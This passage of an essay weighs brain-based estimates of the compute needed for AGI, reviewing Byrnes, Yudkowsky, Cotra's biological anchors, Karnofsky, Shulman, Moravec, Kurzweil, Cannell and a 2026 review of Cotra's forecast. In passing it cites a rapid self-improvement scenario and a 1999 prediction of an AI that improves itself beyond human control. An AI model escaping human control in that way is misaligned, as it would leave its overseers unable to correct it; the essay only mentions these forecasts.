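Byrnes thinks that present AI is missing a better learning method and that this method will need little compute. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AGI with von Neumann's ability at human speed, once programmers know how to build one and have had about three years to refine it. If training resembled a human childhood, 20 years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would total 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and about 1/7,000 of Grok-3's. A thousand RTX 4090s could do this in about a week if the work could be divided among them. Cannell also expects training to take around a thousand cards, though he attributes this to memory rather than compute.

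In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes defends a scenario that Yudkowsky popularized, in which a small team using very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat, whose thickest part is closer to the hands. These are weak precedents for AI, because far more people are looking for advances in AI and far more money is at stake.

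The brain itself is a stronger argument, because it learns to reason from about one seven-hundredth as much text as GPT-3 had. A method that needs little data must therefore exist, but it doesn't follow that the method also needs little compute. By the central estimate, the brain uses three times as much compute over a lifetime as GPT-3 used in training. Byrnes's estimate is well below that only because it assumes a lower figure for the brain's computing power.

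Someone could also discover the method long before anyone makes it efficient. Byrnes doubts that the first AGI will necessarily need one of the world's largest computers, because researchers run far more experiments on small machines, and a start-up or university group might find the right algorithm on one. But he thinks that if his estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses, compensate with scale, and still not have found the principle several years later.

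## What brain-based figures still tell a forecaster

Brain compute could be evidence about the compute of the first AGI even if, as premise 5 holds, it sets neither an upper nor a lower bound. Similarly, a mother's height puts no limit on her daughter's, but knowing it helps in guessing the daughter's height. Yudkowsky thinks brain compute is almost worthless even as evidence, and he argues for this mainly by comparing computation with energy.

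### The 20-watt argument

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky responds to a character who has added up all the computation in the evolution of brains. He argues that if matching nature's use of a resource were a good reason to expect AGI, the same would be true of any resource. Nobody expects that giving a computer the 20 watts a brain uses will produce AGI, so the general principle must be wrong.

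People know much less about how brains and AGIs use computation than about how they use energy. Yudkowsky argues that ignorance about both is no reason to expect their compute requirements to match ("an unknown key does not open an unknown lock"). He adds that forecasters who can foresee that learning the details would weaken the comparison should already trust it less.

The argument refutes the general principle, but the number of operations a system performs is related to its performance in a way that its power use is not. Developers who use more operations to train a language model get a better model, by a roughly predictable amount. Supplying more power to the same chips for the same calculation only produces more heat. Energy matters because it powers operations, so once a forecaster knows how many operations a system performs, its power use adds little information about its abilities.

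This shows that compute improves performance within one method. Comparing AGI with a brain also requires that a given number of operations produce roughly similar performance in two different methods. In 2022, Jacob Cannell tried to supply evidence of this. He estimated how many operations eight brains or parts of brains perform while they learn, and listed them with the training compute of nine artificial networks. The list includes a honeybee at 10¹⁷ operations, the image-recognition network AlexNet (2012) at 5 × 10¹⁷, a cat at 2 × 10²¹, a network that plays Minecraft at 5 × 10²², and a human at 10²⁵. Cannell argues that their order by number of operations matches their order by ability.

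Ranking brains and machines by power would make no sense, because the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet drew far more than a human brain's 20 watts. But Cannell's list is only weak evidence. No test compares a Minecraft-playing AI with a cat, and AlphaGo ranks above a lizard although it can only play Go. At best, the list suggests that operations in brains and machines are comparable to within a few orders of magnitude.

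### Cotra's 2020 report

In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes how Ajeya Cotra forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and assumed that AI would need ten times as many operations to do the same work, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a human-level system. She based this ratio on comparisons of natural designs with human ones and of AI systems with animals. In one of these, a StarCraft-playing program used about as much running compute as a honeybee and seemed about as impressive, though Alexander says he has "no idea what this means".

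At about 10 FLOP/s per parameter, the system would have 10¹⁵ parameters, several thousand times as many as GPT-3. The compute needed to train it depends on how long it must act before its performance can be measured, which Cotra calls the horizon. The horizon is about a second for playing a slot machine and may be ten years for starting a company. She considered three horizons and added three anchors of other kinds.

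| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights leave 10% for the possibility that none of the six is right. The figure for evolution is the product of 10²⁰ animals, 10⁵ FLOP/s per animal, and the 10¹⁶ seconds for which animals have had neurons. The calculation counts every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because other animals hardly affect the total.

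Cotra then worked out when someone could afford these amounts. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, more money than exists. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every two or three years and the price of compute to halve every two and a half. If both halve every two and a half years, the cost falls about 65,000-fold in 20 years, to roughly $150 billion. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, which by Alexander's estimate would bring it to around $100 billion in 2040. Combining all the anchors, she gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

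Alexander tried changing her assumptions. He gave more weight to the human lifetime, cut maximum spending from 1% of national income to 0.1%, and assumed that algorithms would improve faster and prices would fall more slowly. The median moved only to about 2065, partly because some of his changes offset each other.

### A range for the ratio

One reader of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* accepted that nobody knows how efficiently AI will use computation compared with the brain, but argued that a forecaster can give the ratio of the two efficiencies a probability distribution. Knowing more about the brain would then still reduce the total uncertainty.

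How much a brain-based figure would help depends on how uncertain the ratio of AGI training compute to brain compute is. Suppose a forecaster estimates that a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning and is 80% sure that the true figure is within a factor of ten either way. They guess that training an AGI with current methods would take a million times as much, or 10³⁰ FLOP. If the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares. An uncertainty of one order of magnitude about the brain and three about the ratio gives √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 orders of magnitude.

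The table converts these ranges into dates using two rates of growth in compute, adjusted for better algorithms. Cotra's assumptions imply growth by a factor of 3.6 a year, and later measurements suggest a factor of 10.7.

| 80% range for the ratio, either way | 80% range for AGI's training compute (FLOP) | Years either side, at 3.6 times a year | Years either side, at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
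| 1 order of magnitude | 4 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³¹ | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 7 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10³³ | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 8 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10³⁵ | 9.2 | 5.0 |

If neuroscientists now measured the brain's compute exactly, the forecaster in the top row could narrow the range of dates by about nine months on each side at the slower rate. The forecaster in the bottom row could narrow it by about two months. Even these gains depend on the ratio staying the same when the figure for the brain changes. The ratio will change if the extra operations do work that a program could do with little compute.

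When Yudkowsky claims that brain compute is very little evidence, he is therefore putting the ratio in the bottom row or below it. He doesn't think careful statistics can help there. Under his joke law, the IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. If someone guesses that it now takes an IQ of 200, and that the cleverest people have 190, the forecast is that the Earth will be in danger in 15 years. Averaging several guesses at the required IQ doesn't improve the forecast if nobody can find out the true number.

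A forecast can be very confident even if it covers a wide range of dates. Yudkowsky imagines someone who reasons that people have existed for about 50,000 years without building AGI, so it will probably take about 50,000 more. This forecast is extremely spread out, yet it implies about a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years. A forecaster who centres a wide range on 2050 has also made a substantive choice by picking that year.

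But people have to act on some view of when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky concedes that anyone's plans imply probabilities, and that his own behaviour suggests a median well before 2050. He prefers not to name a year because he fears a stated number would be worse than his intuitions. Even a poor range is better than none for someone deciding whether to start a long degree or a ten-year research project.

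### A soft upper bound

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended a more limited use of the figures. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) explains Cotra's reasoning that once developers could afford the route to AGI whose cost she had estimated, somebody would probably take it or find a cheaper one. She did not assume that they would take that route, so her dates would be a soft upper bound, meaning dates by which AGI will probably have arrived.

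Cotra nevertheless treated her median as a central estimate. She thought the model was too optimistic about the near future, when testing, regulation or a shortage of data could delay a system that developers could already afford to train. She thought it was too pessimistic about dates as far away as 2075, because people would probably have found another way to build such a system by then.

In the dialogue, OpenPhil asks how a calculation can supply an upper bound and still be uninformative. Yudkowsky answers that the bound holds only if the route whose compute it estimates would work, and he suspects it wouldn't. But if that route may fail however much compute it gets, the true date could as easily be later than 2050 as earlier. So he has to concede OpenPhil's point and base his belief in earlier dates on his own view of AI, not on a flaw in the calculation.

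How useful a soft upper bound is depends on how confident the forecaster is that the route it assumes would work. Suppose a forecaster thinks the route has a 60% chance of working and, if it would work, a 50% chance of being affordable by 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then at least 30%, and any cheaper routes add to it. If the route has only a 20% chance of working, the minimum falls to 10%. Yudkowsky called the assumption that the route would work "not only tentative but probably false", while Karnofsky thought a slightly modified version was tentative and probably true. Facts about the brain help to estimate the size of the network, but judging whether such a network would work requires evidence about machine learning.

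One commenter saw a narrow use for the figures even if Yudkowsky is right. Many people treat the brain's complexity as a lower bound and expect AGI only after 2100. Showing them that even large, brain-inspired compute estimates imply earlier dates might persuade them to take those dates seriously.

Yudkowsky also offers people who insist on biology a better way to use it. They can imagine a scale that runs from the compute of all evolution, which he puts at about 10⁴³ operations, down to the compute of a single brain. In 1960, researchers with unlimited computing power but no idea how minds work might have had to re-run evolution. Gradient descent has since lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, towards that of a single brain. The requirement should keep falling as people learn more.

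This is a reason to expect the compute requirement to fall, but it can't predict when AGI will arrive, because a forecaster would have to guess the speed of future discoveries. Yudkowsky calls it a clever argument for people who will keep making the underlying mistake. It also assumes the requirement will fall only to the compute of one brain, although he believes a good enough program would need far less.

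Yudkowsky's remark that the brain's software is not even 1% efficient compares it with the best possible program, not with the first AGI. Karnofsky instead reads the remark as a prediction that AGI's software will be well over 100 times as efficient as the brain's. He wouldn't bet on that for an AGI built in the coming decades, and he is right that it would be a bold bet.

### Compute and the alternatives

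Carl Shulman, who has worked with both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, argued for building forecasts around compute because it accounts for most of the change in the inputs to AI progress. Those inputs are compute, researchers' labour and time. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, while labour has grown by only a few. More compute also leads to better algorithms, because researchers can run more experiments and try methods that only work at large scale.

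Vanessa Kosoy objected that slow growth in labour doesn't mean slow growth in knowledge, because even a constant number of researchers keeps adding discoveries. Shulman replied that other evidence can separate the contributions of hardware and software. Researchers can run old and new programs on the same machines, or look at what happened to AI when hardware suddenly changed, as when graphics chips became available for general calculations. He thought such evidence showed that hardware had contributed more.

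If Shulman is right, forecasters should watch compute closely, but they can't infer from his argument how much compute AGI needs. A forecaster could accept everything he says and estimate that amount from trends in the performance of AI models, without referring to the brain.

Yudkowsky subtitled his dialogue about brain-based forecasting "The Trick That Never Works". Paul Christiano objected that nobody can claim this about a forecasting method without naming another that did better on the same problem. He thought brain-based forecasts had done fairly well against the alternatives. Oliver Habryka, another commenter, replied that good forecasters often can't explain their whole method and that a criticism can be useful without offering a replacement. Christiano accepted that, but said that a claim about the historical record needs evidence from that record.

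### Moravec, Kurzweil and Cannell

The dialogue's main historical example is Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. In the dialogue, he predicts AGI for about 2010. Several readers looked up his book, *Mind Children*, and disputed that he had made this prediction. In the passage Christiano found, Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to do so by 2030. Christiano took him to mean that AI would transform the world sometime between those dates. Another commenter cited the words "Human equivalence in 40 years", which imply 2028.

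How badly the forecast failed depends on which date Moravec meant. If he meant 2010, he was wrong by well over a decade. If he meant 2028, it is too early to judge the forecast, and his expectations for hardware have held up well, since one gaming card now exceeds 10¹³ FLOP/s. Karnofsky was impressed even by a 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020. He expected transformative AI around 2060 when he wrote, and he thought Moravec's range was much closer than the common view that such AI was nowhere near. Christiano found Moravec more reasonable than the young Yudkowsky, who in 1999 called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human control and expected a nanotechnology war before 2015.

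Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching a brain takes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and that a $1,000 computer would provide them in 2023. The RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, has an advertised speed of 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about 1/240 of that, though it can do more at lower precision. Kurzweil also extended the hardware trend to 2059, decades after he expected machines to match people. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why the trend would keep its old pace once AIs could do the research thousands of times faster. Kurzweil answered that the trend would continue because of their faster research.

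Yudkowsky suspects that forecasters choose dates that sound reasonable, then find calculations to support them. He cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts AGI 30 years away, and notes that Cotra's 2020 report, with a median near 2050, matches it exactly. Matthew Barnett tested the rule on a collection of past forecasts. When he left out all dates after 2100, the median forecast was 25 years away, but a trend line through the full set fitted the rule poorly. Karnofsky pointed out that people had used Cotra's report to support medians from under 15 years to 40, so the method doesn't have to produce a forecast of 30 years.

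Cannell used his list of brains and networks to forecast a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. He expected AI to match people between 2026 and 2032, as training compute passed the human figure of 10²⁵ operations. Developers reached that figure sooner than he expected. Training GPT-4 took twice as much compute in 2023, and training Grok-3 took 46 times as much in 2025. Both models are consistent with his theory, because he allowed for an error of about one order of magnitude in the figure and expected compute to remain the obstacle until systems were several orders of magnitude above it. Each further tenfold increase without AGI would count against the theory.

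### Cotra's forecast six years later

When Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), most forecasters expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040. Alexander credits her with foreseeing that bigger training runs would drive progress and that companies would build giant data centres. Her estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, but she left out the trend towards longer training runs.

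Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic progress. She expected methods to improve by about 30% a year, while Alexander uses an estimate of 200%. She had relied mainly on how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. Alexander explains that progress is slower on easy tasks like that one, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra had warned in her report that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

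Small differences in the yearly growth rate compound into large differences in the forecast date. According to Alexander, the model had to cross about twelve orders of magnitude between the AI of 2020 and AGI. That takes about 22 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, and about 12 years at 10.7 times a year. Correcting only the rate for algorithms gives growth of about 8.3 times a year, which takes about 13 years. John Crox checked a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, against data from Epoch AI and found that the corrected version gives 2030 instead of 2043. An error of two orders of magnitude in the estimate of the brain's compute would matter much less, shifting the date by about two years at 10.7 times a year.

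Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, criticised Cotra for using single values instead of ranges for rates like these. The spread in her results came largely from the anchors, so her model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider likely.

As of early 2026, Alexander had seen no change of method as drastic as the one he thought Yudkowsky was predicting, and the existing approach had kept improving fairly smoothly, which favours Cotra's side of their dispute. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come before 2050 either because current methods would succeed quickly or because people would find better ones, and Alexander thinks this was "basically on the mark".

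None of this confirms the anchors. Forecasters have been able to check only the model's prices, spending and algorithms, which involve no biology. The corrected date of 2030 matches what many people now expect, but their expectation is also a forecast. Alexander found that the anchors hardly affect the median, because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same answer. He couldn't tell whether that showed good judgement or luck.

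Developers are beginning to test the smaller anchors. At Alexander's rate for algorithms, five years of progress made each operation do as much as about 243 did in 2020, so Grok-3's 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP were equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020. The anchor with a horizon of minutes is about nine times higher, less than a year's growth at the measured pace. Alexander had already ruled out the shortest horizon because AI could do most tasks that take a person seconds but was not yet AGI.

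The ratio between AI and the brain is the weakest step in getting from the biology to a forecast date. In a comment on the review, which Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph noted that Cotra had put AI about two and a half orders of magnitude behind the brain, give or take one. Alexander's earlier essay mentions a penalty of one order of magnitude, which would lower the requirement about thirtyfold. Cotra's evidence included dialysis machines, which are less efficient than kidneys, solar panels, which are more efficient than leaves, and the energy efficiency of a V100 chip. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020, since they would give nearly the same ratio in 2000 or 2040.

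The ratio can't have stayed constant for 40 years if algorithms were improving. If the compute needed for a fixed task halves every two and a half years, it falls by a factor of 256 in 20 years, or nearly two and a half orders of magnitude. If the compute needed to run a model falls at that rate, the ratio should have changed between 2000 and 2020 by more than Cotra's whole margin of error. Alexander asked his readers whether everyone had missed this.
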